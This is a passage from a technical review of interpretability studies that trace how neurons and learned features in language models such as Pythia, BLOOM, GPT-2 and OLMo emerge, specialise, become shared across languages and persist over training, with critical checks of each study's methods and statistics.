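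These neurons tend to respond very differently to similar inputs, often when the sums for both inputs are negative. The GeLU function turns −0.5 into −0.15 and −3 into −0.004, so a neuron can distinguish two tokens even when both sums are negative. Kong and colleagues examined the ten pairs of tokens that neuron 5176, in the second layer of Pythia-1.4B, separated most strongly. Most of the tokens were function words, such as "for" and "the", and both sums were negative in eight of the ten pairs. Other neurons in the layer separated "and" from other tokens, or picked out numbers or past-tense verbs.

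To see when such neurons form, the researchers studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They took the top 1% of neurons in the second layer at the final checkpoint and measured the same neurons at earlier checkpoints. The neurons' scores rose sharply within the first 25,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, and by then the highest-scoring ones already stood out from the rest of the layer.

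Their weights also settled sooner than those of other neurons. Kong and colleagues compared each neuron's input weights at checkpoints 10,000 steps apart:

change = 1 − (**r**₁ · **r**₂) / (|**r**₁| |**r**₂|)

They divided the result by the layer's average. Wasserstein neurons changed more than average early in training and less later. They may still have been changing later, since the measure only compares them with the rest of the layer. The checkpoints were 21 billion tokens apart, too far to show what happened to these neurons around step 512, when the German detectors appeared.

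### Whether grammar comes to depend on them

Kong and colleagues tested the neurons' importance by setting every negative sum to zero and leaving positive sums unchanged. They measured the effect on BLiMP and TSE, two collections of sentence pairs such as "The author laughs loudly" and "The author laugh loudly". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

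In Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta, clamping 1% of the neurons in each layer reduced TSE accuracy from 84.4% to 55.2%. It also increased perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss), so the damage to grammar might have come from general damage to the model. As a control, the researchers clamped the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein scores until perplexity had risen by the same amount. This took about 40% of the neurons, and TSE accuracy rose slightly, to 85.9%.

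On eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning, the pattern reversed. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowered Llama's average score by about 4 points, and the control lowered it by about 11. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. In Qwen3 8B, TSE accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 78.6%, and both interventions lowered scores on the other tests by about 2 points. The link with grammar is therefore clear in two of the three models and weaker in the third.

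To see how the effect changed over training, Kong and colleagues clamped the same 5% of neurons at successive checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Clamping caused more errors on both grammar tests at checkpoints where the neurons' average Wasserstein score was higher. This trend was weak or absent when they clamped random neurons or low-scoring neurons matched for perplexity.

These controls make it unlikely that grammar became more sensitive to any damage. But a model that can't yet tell the two sentences apart has no accuracy to lose, so some increase would appear even if the model relied on these neurons for grammar from the moment it learned it. The intervention may also grow stronger, because setting a neuron's sums to zero removes more of the differences between them as they spread further into the negative range. Kong and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their analysis of Llama,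 where clamping, because of how it works, does the most damage to pairs with two negative sums.

This result differs from that for the German neuron, which was good at separating the two languages long before the trigram predictions depended on it. In Pythia-1.4B, the model's dependence on the neurons seems to have grown along with their unusual distributions. One could look for a delay by plotting the damage against the training step, using only checkpoints at which grammatical accuracy has already levelled off.

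### Earlier signs of grammar

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, looked at a much earlier stretch of training. They trained small GPT-2 models and saved them after 1 million tokens, 2 million, 4 million and so on, up to 2,048 million. For each sentence pair in BLiMP, they averaged a layer's output over the sentence and subtracted the result for the ungrammatical version from the result for the grammatical one. This gives a difference vector Δ**h**. Their syntactic sensitivity index for a grammatical rule is

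SSI = (average cosine similarity between Δ**h** for pairs that test the same rule) − (average cosine similarity with Δ**h** for pairs that test other rules)

The index is high if breaking one rule always shifts the layer's output in much the same direction, and breaking other rules shifts it in different directions.

The index stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens, then rose steadily. Ellipsis, as in "She can play the violin, and he can too", showed the earliest signs, mostly in the lower layers. Agreement between words such as "this" and "book" developed more slowly and peaked in the upper layers. In fully trained Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the index increased with model size.

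The effect of more data is less clear. A model trained on 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia had a higher index for "this book" agreement than one trained on 7 gigabytes of other text, but a lower one for irregular forms such as "went". The two collections differ in content as well as size, so either or both could explain these differences.

Duan and colleagues also propose a "critical period" between 2 and 16 million tokens, in which models with different random seeds develop differently before converging. But by their own measure, the normalised difference between two seeds, the models differed less up to 16 million tokens (an average of −0.02) than afterwards (0.19). The measure is also unreliable early on. It divides an absolute difference by the average index of the two models, so it can be negative only where that average is negative.

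The proposed period is also very short. Each update used 1,280 sequences, so if these filled GPT-2's 1,024-token window, 16 million tokens would take about 12 updates. In Pythia they take eight, and the learning rate has barely begun to rise by then.

Other measurements place the main development of grammar later. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) averaged Pythia-6.9B's internal representations over sentences with the same structure and measured how much of the representations these averages accounted for. This syntactic part increased greatly at step 512, after 1.1 billion tokens, though its distribution over the layers still differed from the final one. The part associated with meaning peaked much later. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M learned subject–verb agreement within about 2,000 steps,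 or 4.2 billion tokens.

Duan and colleagues' evidence about neurons is weaker than their evidence about layers. They define a neuron as a unit of the feed-forward layer, but they count 9,216 neurons in GPT-2 Small, whose feed-forward layers contain 36,864 units. Their count equals 12 layers times the 768 entries of the running state, so their "neurons" seem to be entries of the running state at each layer.

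Setting about 5% of these entries to zero raised GPT-2's perplexity on grammatical sentences by 631, while zeroing random entries barely raised it. In Pythia-2.8B, a similar intervention raised perplexity by 16,414 more than the random control did. A model with a perplexity that high predicts about as badly as one guessing among 16,000 equally likely tokens. The intervention evidently disrupted prediction in general, and without a control like Kong and colleagues', we can learn little from it about grammar in particular.

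Only 1.49% of the selected entries coincided between two seeds. Indices can't be compared across runs, so this low overlap isn't evidence that the models implement grammar with different circuits, though Duan and colleagues interpret it that way.

### Neurons that influence rare words

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, selected neurons by their effect on predictions. They mean-ablated each neuron in the last feed-forward layer of several Pythia and GPT-2 models. The neuron's influence is

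influence = average over rare tokens of |loss after ablation − normal loss|

Rare tokens were English words in the less frequent half of the vocabulary. Taking the absolute value means a neuron counts as influential whether it makes rare words more or less likely. Since no later layer can process the output of these neurons, their entire influence is direct.

When the researchers ranked the neurons by influence, most of the influential ones followed a power law:

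log(influence) ≈ β − κ log(rank)

Under this rule, doubling the rank always reduces the influence by the same factor. In Pythia-410M, about 11% of the neurons followed it. The top 1.7%, roughly 70 neurons, formed a plateau of greater influence than the rule predicts, and the influence of the remaining 87.4% fell much faster with rank. Liu and colleagues call these three groups "phases", but they are ranges of the ranking, not periods of training.

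The plateau developed gradually. Early in training, the most influential neurons lay close to the power law. Later, the top four or five rose above it, and by late training about the top 20 did. Liu and colleagues plot this progression without stating the training steps, so it can't be dated precisely in tokens. Their curves also track ranks rather than particular neurons, so the plateau would look the same even if a different neuron ranked first at each checkpoint.

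In a second paper, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li defined rare tokens more strictly, keeping only the least frequent 15% after removing extremely rare ones that behaved erratically. The plateau now contained about 1% of neurons, and it was absent when they repeated the analysis with common tokens. This supports the idea that these neurons matter especially for rare words.

The second paper also asks whether the plateau neurons are clustered or scattered. Since the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, Liu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activation reveals about each other neuron's, then looked for groups with strong connections. A modularity score near 0 means there are no distinct groups:

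| Model | Plateau neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.27 | 0.18 |

They conclude that the neurons are scattered, because the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. But the plateau neurons scored higher in all five models, which would happen only about 3% of the time if each model were equally likely to go either way. This is evidence for some clustering, though not proof, because the models aren't fully independent.

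Evidence that the neurons act together is mixed. The plateau neurons' activations vary along somewhat fewer independent directions than those of random neurons, but the average correlations between influential neurons in the first paper's appendix are tiny, at most 0.052.

### A dimension that responds to "work"

Researchers who want to follow a concept through training often can't find one neuron that represents it. A common alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features. But each checkpoint needs its own autoencoder, and two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same activations. A feature that seems to appear during training might be one the earlier checkpoint's autoencoder missed.

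Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *TopK Language Models* by changing the language model. In all but the last two layers, their models keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 entries in each layer's output and set the rest to zero. In an ordinary transformer, a concept can correspond to any combination of entries. In these models, the cutoff applies to each entry separately, which makes single entries more likely to represent recognisable concepts. Such an entry keeps the same index throughout training, as an ordinary neuron does, and also from layer to layer, because every layer adds to the same running state.

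Entry 894, for example, responds to "work" in a finished 24-layer model. During the first 1,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, it responded selectively to the word only in the lower layers. Later in training it did so in nearly all layers.

The training procedure may have affected this timing. Takahashi and colleagues phased in the cutoff over the first 4,000 of 20,000 steps because an abrupt start made training harder. At step 1,000, the model still kept entries outside the top 64 at three quarters of their normal strength. The response to "work" may have spread through the layers because the model had learned more about the word, or because the cutoff increasingly forced it to use one entry.

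To test the entry's effect, the researchers added a constant to it in layer 22 while the finished model continued "Once upon a time". The story turned to a power plant, a challenging project and a huge engine. The entry can evidently influence the output, but this is one story from one checkpoint, and a large artificial increase doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the entry. Repeating the test at earlier checkpoints would show whether the entry already had this effect when it responded only in the lower layers.

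The cutoff also worsened performance in the larger 24-layer model, raising perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63 and reducing accuracy on an easy science test from 64% to 33%. Guessing gives about 25% on that test. The example shows that the method can follow a concept through training, but not how often single entries develop this way or whether ordinary models learn concepts on a similar schedule.

### Comparing the dates

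Counting in tokens puts the different training runs on one scale:

| Development | Model | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic sensitivity index starts to rise | GPT-2 Small, retrained | 2 million |
| "Work" entry starts to spread beyond the lower layers | TopK model | about 1 billion |
| Syntactic part of representations jumps | Pythia-6.9B | 1.1 billion |
| Subject–verb agreement is largely learned | Pythia-410M and 1B | 4.2 billion |
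| German neuron reaches an F1 score of 0.90 | Pythia-70M | 6.3 billion |
| German trigrams start to depend on the neuron | Pythia-70M | about 42 billion |
| Most of the rise in Wasserstein scores is over | Pythia, 70M to 12B | about 52 billion |

Some of these dates mark the start of a change and others mark its end, so the 25,000-fold gap between the first and last rows doesn't measure how much sooner models learn grammar than form Wasserstein neurons. As a rough pattern within Pythia, representations of grammar, agreement and German detection develop substantially in the first few billion tokens, while some changes in how neurons work, or in what depends on them, continue for tens of billions more.

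After 1 billion tokens, the TopK model has made about twice as many updates as Pythia and is further through its warm-up, so equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal amounts of learning, even on a common scale.

### Looking back from the final checkpoint

Kong and colleagues chose their Wasserstein neurons at the end of training, and Takahashi and colleagues found the "work" entry in a finished model. Selecting neurons after training is a natural way to find ones worth explaining, but it excludes any neuron that had the role earlier and lost it. Quirke and colleagues would have missed most of the short-lived German detectors in Pythia-70M if they had selected neurons only at the final checkpoint.

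The selection can also make constant turnover look like gradual emergence. As an invented example, suppose that 10 neurons in a layer of 1,000 have a certain role at every checkpoint. Between checkpoints, half of them lose it and randomly chosen neurons take their places:

| Checkpoint | Neurons with the role | Of the final ten, number with the role | Of the first ten, number with the role |
|---|---|---|---|
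| 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.7 |

The layer as a whole never changed, but a researcher who traced the final ten neurons back through training would see the role emerge, while one who followed the first ten forward would see it disappear.

Turnover this fast doesn't fit the Wasserstein neurons. Their scores rose mostly in the first 25,000 steps, whereas such fast turnover would have made them rise mostly near the end of training. Many of the neurons in the final group must therefore have developed their unusual distributions early and kept them. But the finding doesn't show whether most neurons that develop such distributions early keep them, because other neurons may have had equally high scores at step 25,000 and then lost them.

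The selection could also explain part of the finding that the neurons' weights settle sooner. A neuron whose weights keep changing is more likely to lose its unusual distribution and drop out of the final top 1%. The remaining neurons would then tend to have stable weights, even if forming such a distribution did not stabilise them.

This also matters for the clamping experiment, because grammar at an early checkpoint might have depended just as much on Wasserstein neurons, but on different ones. Clamping the final group would then do little harm at first and more later, as grammar came to depend on its members. Such a shift is plausible, since *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a model whose behaviour settled while the neurons responsible for it kept changing. To check for it, researchers could choose the top 5% afresh at each checkpoint and compare the damage from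 clamping them with the damage from clamping the fixed group.

Other ways of choosing neurons avoid part of the bias. Quirke and colleagues could see the early wave of German detectors because they searched every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues seem to have ranked neurons afresh at each checkpoint. This shows how influence is distributed over time, but researchers also have to record which neurons hold each rank.

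*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for features instead of neurons. The researchers train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features from several checkpoints together. A feature can matter at some checkpoints and not at others, so the method can identify features that emerge, persist or vanish. But it would miss a feature that appeared and vanished between two checkpoints, because it compares only a few. The researchers choose these by looking for sudden changes in accuracy and in the model's activations.

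## 2025: from language-specific neurons to neurons shared across languages

A model trained on several languages could use separate neurons for "earthquake" and the Spanish "terremoto", or the same neurons for both. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) argue in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* that models begin with separate neurons and later come to share them, because a model has too little capacity to store every concept once per language.

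Riemenschneider and Frank studied two models from BLOOM, a family trained on 46 natural languages: BLOOM-560M, with 560 million parameters, and BLOOM-7B1, with 7.1 billion. The smaller model trained for 659,500 steps on 341 billion tokens, according to BigScience's model page, *bloom-560m*. That is about half a million tokens per step, a quarter as many as in a Pythia step. Because BLOOM has few public checkpoints, they also trained their own model with 257 million parameters on 16 languages. They saved it at every power of two up to step 131,072 and at every 5,000th step.

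### Language identity across the layers

To see where BLOOM-560M represents the language of a text, they took 100 sentences in each language, picked a random token from each sentence and recorded the running state at that token after every layer. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression to predict the language, using 80 sentences in each language for training and the other 20 for testing. This probe took all 1,024 entries of the state as input, whereas Quirke and colleagues' probe for German used a single neuron.

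At step 1,000, the probe worked well in every layer, and slightly better in later ones. Its accuracy was still high throughout the model at step 10,000, so the layers diverged only after that. By step 400,000, accuracy was only 57% in the first layer. It rose until layer 5, declined until layer 14, then recovered to about its earlier level in the last layers. The other two models showed the same general trend.

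Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that the middle layers come to represent meaning in a way that depends less on language, while the last layers need information about the language to predict the next word. The language must still be recoverable from the middle layers' states despite the lower score, at least by combining several positions, because those states are the last layers' only input. The probe was trained on only 80 sentences per language, so its accuracy may also fall as the states come to hold more other information.

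### Scoring neurons for a concept

The probe describes whole layers. To study single neurons, Riemenschneider and Frank chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each, they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contained it and 1,000 that didn't, and machine-translated them all into the other languages. They then scored every neuron separately for each concept and language.

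The score is average precision. It ranks the sentences by the neuron's highest activation on any token, and notes what share of the sentences so far contain the concept each time it reaches one that does. The average of these shares is the score. In this invented example, three of six sentences are about earthquakes:

| Rank by activation | English sentence | Share so far | Spanish sentence | Share so far |
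|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | earthquake | 1/1 | other | |
| 2 | other | | earthquake | 1/2 |
| 3 | earthquake | 2/3 | other | |
| 4 | earthquake | 3/4 | other | |
| 5 | other | | earthquake | 2/5 |
| 6 | other | | earthquake | 3/6 |

The neuron scores (1 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.81 in English and (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.47 in Spanish, so it detects earthquakes much better in English. A perfect neuron would score 1. In the real data, a neuron that ranked the sentences at random would score between about 0.09 and 0.5, depending on how many of them contain the concept.

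### How far the languages agree

For each concept, every language now has a list of scores, one per neuron. Riemenschneider and Frank compared these lists between languages by computing the correlation between them, the proportion of the 500 highest-scoring neurons that two languages share, and the mutual information, which is how much knowing a neuron's score in one language reduces uncertainty about its score in another.

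All three measures rose together. Most of the increase in correlation came between steps 1,000 and 100,000 (0.5 to 52 billion tokens), and the later checkpoints were almost indistinguishable. On average, two languages came to share 83 of their top 500 neurons. BLOOM-560M has about 98,000 neurons, so two random sets of 500 would have only two or three in common.

The mutual information adds little to the correlation. If the two lists followed a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, it would be

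mutual information = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

so it would have to rise whenever a positive correlation did. Riemenschneider and Frank treat it as a measure of compression, but it measures how similar two lists are, not how much of the model's capacity a concept takes up.

Shared words could explain some of the agreement, because translations keep many names and numbers. At step 1,000 the top neurons were concentrated in the first layer, where such surface cues matter most. But the later overlap between languages developed mainly in layers 10 to 17, which suggests that it reflects more than spelling. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu also agreed closely, although they use different scripts.

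A shared neuron may still respond to something broader than the concept. The list of senses includes "earthquake" and "aftershock", and a neuron that responds to natural disasters in general would score well on both. Comparing the top neurons for "earthquake" in Spanish with those for unrelated concepts in English would show how much of the overlap is specific to earthquakes.

Riemenschneider and Frank chose the top 500 neurons again at each checkpoint, so the overlap could also have risen because different neurons entered the top 500. Tracking the Spanish neurons from step 10,000 by index would show whether the neurons for "terremoto" began to respond to "earthquake" or other neurons replaced them.

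### Spanish neurons and English text

To test whether the neurons influence what the model writes, Riemenschneider and Frank took the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish and fixed each at its median activation on Spanish sentences containing the concept. They gave the model no prompt apart from a marker that opens a text, generated 100 texts for each of the 200 concepts, and identified the languages with software:

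| Step | Tokens seen | Share of training | Main languages of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.2% | none (mostly punctuation) |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 1.5% | Spanish, with a good deal of English |
| 100,000 | 52 billion | 15% | English, then Chinese and Spanish |
| 200,000 | 103 billion | 30% | French more prominent than before |
| 300,000 | 155 billion | 45% | Chinese, English and French |
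| 400,000 | 207 billion | 61% | English, with much less Spanish |

At step 400,000, for example, the Spanish neurons for "earthquake" produced an English text about strong earthquakes in Japan. The score compares Spanish sentences only with other Spanish sentences, so detecting Spanish does not raise a neuron's score. The Spanish output at step 10,000 therefore suggests that the neurons for a concept were still tied to Spanish words.

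The later switch to English is harder to interpret because English is the largest language in BLOOM's training data, so a model with no prompt may write English unless something steers it towards another language. The switch is good evidence that the neurons no longer steered the model strongly towards Spanish. It is less certain whether they still conveyed the concept, because Riemenschneider and Frank counted the languages of the generated texts but gave only examples of their content. Some of these examples are vague, such as the Chinese neurons for "earthquake" producing a passage about a city facing no obvious risk.

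Neurons chosen from Swahili text produced little Swahili at any checkpoint. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute this to the small amount of Swahili in the model's training data, but the generated text still shows a language-specific stage only for languages with plenty of data.

### What the BLOOM checkpoints can't show

BLOOM-560M has eight public checkpoints from during training, and two of them are faulty. TingchenFu's bug report, *There might be some thing wrong with the 500,000 and 600,000 step*, lists the perplexity of all eight on English text. It falls from 392 at step 1,000 to 71 at step 10,000 and 50 at step 400,000, but is 71 again at step 500,000 and 320,322 at step 600,000. The file for step 500,000 appears to be a copy of the one for step 10,000, since a perplexity of 71 fits much better early in training.

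Faults like these can be mistaken for findings. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, measured how much languages share the entries of the running state that encode grammatical features. In BLOOM-560M, the overlap nearly vanished at step 600,000. They suggested that small models may pass through poor configurations late in training, but acknowledged that the checkpoint might have been saved incorrectly. Given the perplexity, a damaged file is the more likely explanation.

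Riemenschneider and Frank left out two checkpoints of each BLOOM model that appeared to be corrupted. For BLOOM-560M, this leaves no checkpoints between steps 10,000 and 100,000, a gap of 47 billion tokens in which the output switched from Spanish to English and the probe results began to change. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data whether either change was sudden, or whether neurons became shared before or after the early layers lost language information. Their own model has checkpoints at much shorter intervals and showed the same trends, but they ran the text-generation test only on BLOOM-560M.

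Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. They recorded the model's activations while it translated a word such as "mill" between several pairs of languages, averaged them, and inserted the average while the model translated "skirt" from Estonian to French. If the model then writes the French word for "mill", the average must carry a meaning that the model can use to write French. This worked from early in training, and representations specific to one language didn't strongly precede the shared ones.

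That seems to contradict Riemenschneider and Frank's order of events, but EuroLLM could have had an earlier language-specific stage that ended before its first checkpoint. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens. If its checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are about 150 billion tokens apart, and the first comes long after the point in training where BLOOM switched to English.

### Does limited capacity cause the sharing?

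Riemenschneider and Frank propose that a model first memorises each language separately, then runs short of capacity and merges what the languages have in common. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not test it by varying the model's capacity.

In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) trained small BERT models on English and a copy of English in which every token had a different ID number from the original, so that the two "languages" had the same structure but no words in common. They scored how well a model matched words and sentences across the two, from 0 to 1. The small model scored 0.70, and a model 12 times as wide scored 0.58. When they also removed other things the languages shared, such as the vectors that mark word positions, the narrow model scored 0.12 and the wide one 0.00.

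The capacity account predicts this, but the wide model also trained with a much lower learning rate and largely memorised its small training text. Its perplexity on that text was 2, compared with 9 for the narrow model, and it did worse on new text. Overfitting could therefore have reduced the sharing.

In *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) compared BLOOM models from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In the larger models, neurons responded more similarly to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, relative to sentences with different meanings. If languages shared neurons mainly for lack of room, more room should have reduced this similarity. But larger models also learn more from the same data, which could outweigh a weaker pressure to save space.

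Wang and colleagues found the most overlap in the smallest of three BLOOM models, which seems to favour the capacity account, although part of the difference would arise by chance. They compared the 50 most informative entries of the running state in every model, but the state has 1,024 entries in the smallest model and 2,048 in the largest. Random choices would therefore overlap by 4.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest.

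The mix of languages affects sharing even when capacity stays fixed. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, also used copies of English. When two copies each made up half the data, the vectors for equivalent tokens were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. With a 90/10 split, the average was 0.28, and the benefit of an uneven split grew with larger models and longer training. Their results for real languages were inconclusive. A dominant language isn't always necessary for sharing. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports the usual sharing in the middle layers of a GPT-2 trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

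Similar representations can develop even in models trained separately on different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found a rotation that maps the running state of a model trained only on English onto that of a model trained only on German. When they inserted rotated English states into the German model during a test of factual knowledge, the German model usually gave the English model's answer. Competition for space between languages can't explain this, because each model had only one language to store.

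But a rotation mixes all the entries of the state, so two models can arrange concepts in the same way without using corresponding neurons. The common structure of languages may explain why their representations are so similar, but a single model may put them in the same neurons for a different reason. It may lack room for separate neurons, or it may share them because reuse speeds up learning. Once later layers can continue an English text about earthquakes, predictions for a Spanish text improve immediately if that text activates the same neurons.

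Training models of several widths on the same multilingual data and comparing them at the same loss could separate these two explanations. If lack of room drives the sharing, wider models should share fewer neurons, relative to chance, and start sharing later. If reuse drives it, extra width should make little difference. Under the first explanation, adding more English text should also increase sharing, even if the amount of Spanish stays the same, because the English takes up room.

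### Comparison with the German detectors in Pythia

The early stage in BLOOM resembles the one in Pythia-70M, where 229 neurons became selective for German and most soon lost that selectivity. In both models, information about language was widespread early in training and less so later. Both models may first separate languages by crude cues, then free most of their neurons for other uses. This shared explanation is a conjecture that neither study tested.

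The timing doesn't match well. Pythia's detectors peaked at around 1 billion tokens and had mostly faded by 10 billion, while a probe could still identify languages well from BLOOM's layers at 5 billion and became less accurate at some point after that. The measurements also differ, because a probe that reads a whole layer can succeed as long as a few good detectors remain. Most of BLOOM's single-neuron detectors could therefore have faded long before the probe's accuracy fell.

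In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) counted single neurons, which makes their results a closer comparison. They trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on English and Finnish and scored each neuron by its average precision in telling the two languages apart. The number of language-specific neurons fell rapidly at first, much as in Pythia, but then rose for the rest of training. Yet the two languages' representations had begun to align by step 5,000, even in the model trained without added translations.

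So a model can gain language-specific neurons while its languages share more. Zeng and colleagues found that the groups of neurons tied to particular languages shrank as BLOOM-7B1 trained, but they counted only neurons that stood out for one language among many. A neuron that separates English from Finnish might not meet that standard.

Riemenschneider and Frank's model would be good for testing the conjecture because they released its early checkpoints. Running Quirke and colleagues' one-neuron probe on those checkpoints would show whether a wave of short-lived detector neurons appears for each of the 16 languages, and whether the neurons that stop detecting a language come to represent shared concepts.

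## 2025 to early 2026: whether important neurons and learned features persist

In Pythia-70M, most neurons that detected German lost their selectivity within a few thousand steps, while L3N669 kept its role until the end of the run. Two later studies followed much larger groups of neurons over longer stretches of training and reached opposite conclusions about which outcome is typical. In GPT-2, more than 80% of a group kept its status from one checkpoint to the next. In OLMo-7B, a larger model, the neurons that contributed most to known facts were mostly different at each checkpoint. Other researchers doubt that single neurons are the right thing to track, so they track learned combinations of neurons instead.

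### Universal neurons in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* identifies neurons by how closely their activations match those of neurons in other training runs, regardless of what they respond to. The researchers recorded every neuron's activations on 5 million tokens in five GPT-2 Small models with different random seeds, at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of a 400,000-step run. For each neuron in a reference model, they computed its excess correlation with each of the other models, which is its highest correlation with any neuron in that model minus the highest correlation after randomly mixing that model's neurons.

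A neuron counts as universal if its excess is above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues, who devised the measure, averaged it over four models. Here a neuron has to match only one model at a time, so the percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

| Training step | Neurons with an excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
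| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the 0.5 cutoff, the number of universal neurons rose from about 1,750 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 to about 2,100. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, 10 and 11, and lowest in the layers before the middle. If the universal neurons at each checkpoint were a random set, only about 6% would have stayed universal. Some of the losses may be trivial. By the figures above, 58% of the universal neurons at step 100,000 had an excess between 0.5 and 0.6, so a slight drop could put them below the cutoff.

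The study also concludes that universal neurons emerge early, but the first checkpoint it examined comes a quarter of the way through training. By then, the share of universal neurons had reached 83% of its level at step 300,000, so most of the rise presumably happened before that checkpoint. Stanford CRFM (2021), the university centre that trained the models, released more than 600 checkpoints for each run. According to its published schedule, about 300 of them come before step 100,000, including one every 10 steps at the start.

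Persistent universality also does not show that a neuron kept its role. A neuron could match a comma detector in another model at step 100,000, match a detector of medical text at step 300,000, and still count as persistent. A neuron could also respond to the same text throughout but stop counting as universal because its counterpart in the other model changed. Correlating each neuron's activations at step 100,000 with its own activations at step 300,000 would avoid both problems and require only one model.

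Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little. If so, GPT-2 Small would make nearly the same predictions without about 95% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. Zeroing the universal neurons in the first layer also had a far larger effect than zeroing those in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the first two layers respond to a single word and in effect extend the model's table of word vectors, so damage there affects every later layer. The neurons that persist best, which are in the last two layers, therefore matter less in this test than those in the first layer.

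A neuron might persist because nothing pushes it to change. Gurnee and colleagues observed that many universal neurons have near duplicates, and suggested that some could be left over from an earlier stage of training and that the model no longer needs them. They found more support for other explanations, such as that the duplicates differ in the rarer features they respond to.

### Neurons that contribute to facts

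Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, selected neurons by their contribution to correct answers. They used 906 facts and associations of 12 kinds, such as the capital of a country, the opposite of an adjective and the first letter of a word. A neuron's importance for the correct answer *w* is

*I* = ln *p*(*w* | **x** + **o**) − ln *p*(*w* | **x**)

where **x** is the running state that enters the neuron's layer and **o** is what the neuron adds to it. A neuron that raises the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 3% scores ln 1.5, or 0.41. As written, the formula captures something close to a direct effect. It would therefore miss most of L3N669's importance for German trigrams, which comes through later layers.

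They compared two models from the same laboratory. OLMo-7B is dense, meaning that every token passes through all its neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward layers consists of 64 small networks called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. The researchers listed the most important 1% of neurons at each checkpoint and compared consecutive lists *A* and *B* using the Jaccard score:

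*J* = (number of neurons in both lists) / (number in at least one list)

This score is lower than the share of neurons that stay on the list. If both lists contain *n* neurons and have a share *s* in common, then *sn* neurons are in both and (2 − *s*)*n* are in at least one, so

*J* = *s* / (2 − *s*), and *s* = 2*J* / (1 + *J*)

Two random lists of 1% of a model's neurons share 1% of their members on average, which gives a Jaccard score of 0.01/1.99, or 0.5%. OLMo has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so its top 1% is 3,523 neurons. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, so its top 1% is 10,486.

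| Model and step | Jaccard score | Share of list kept | Neurons kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 70,000 | 10.2% | 19% | about 650 | 35 |
| OLMo, 600,000 | 4.9% | 9% | about 330 | 35 |
| OLMoE, 70,000 | 27% | 43% | about 4,460 | 105 |
| OLMoE, 200,000 | 17.1% | 29% | about 3,060 | 105 |
| OLMoE, 1,200,000 | 44.2% | 61% | about 6,430 | 105 |

OLMo's overlap never exceeded 10.2%, but even at the end, nine times as many neurons stayed on the list as chance would predict. For comparison, if exactly 80% of GPT-2's universal neurons at step 100,000 were still universal at step 300,000, the Jaccard score would be 57%.

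The trend is harder to interpret because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. They are 100,000 steps apart from step 100,000 onward but closer together before that, and longer gaps leave more time for change. The spacing may explain part of OLMo's decline and of OLMoE's dip at step 200,000, but not OLMoE's later rise. The fairest comparison between the models covers steps 100,000 to 600,000, where the Jaccard score averages 6.1% in OLMo and 25.3% in OLMoE, equivalent to keeping about 11% and 40% of the list.

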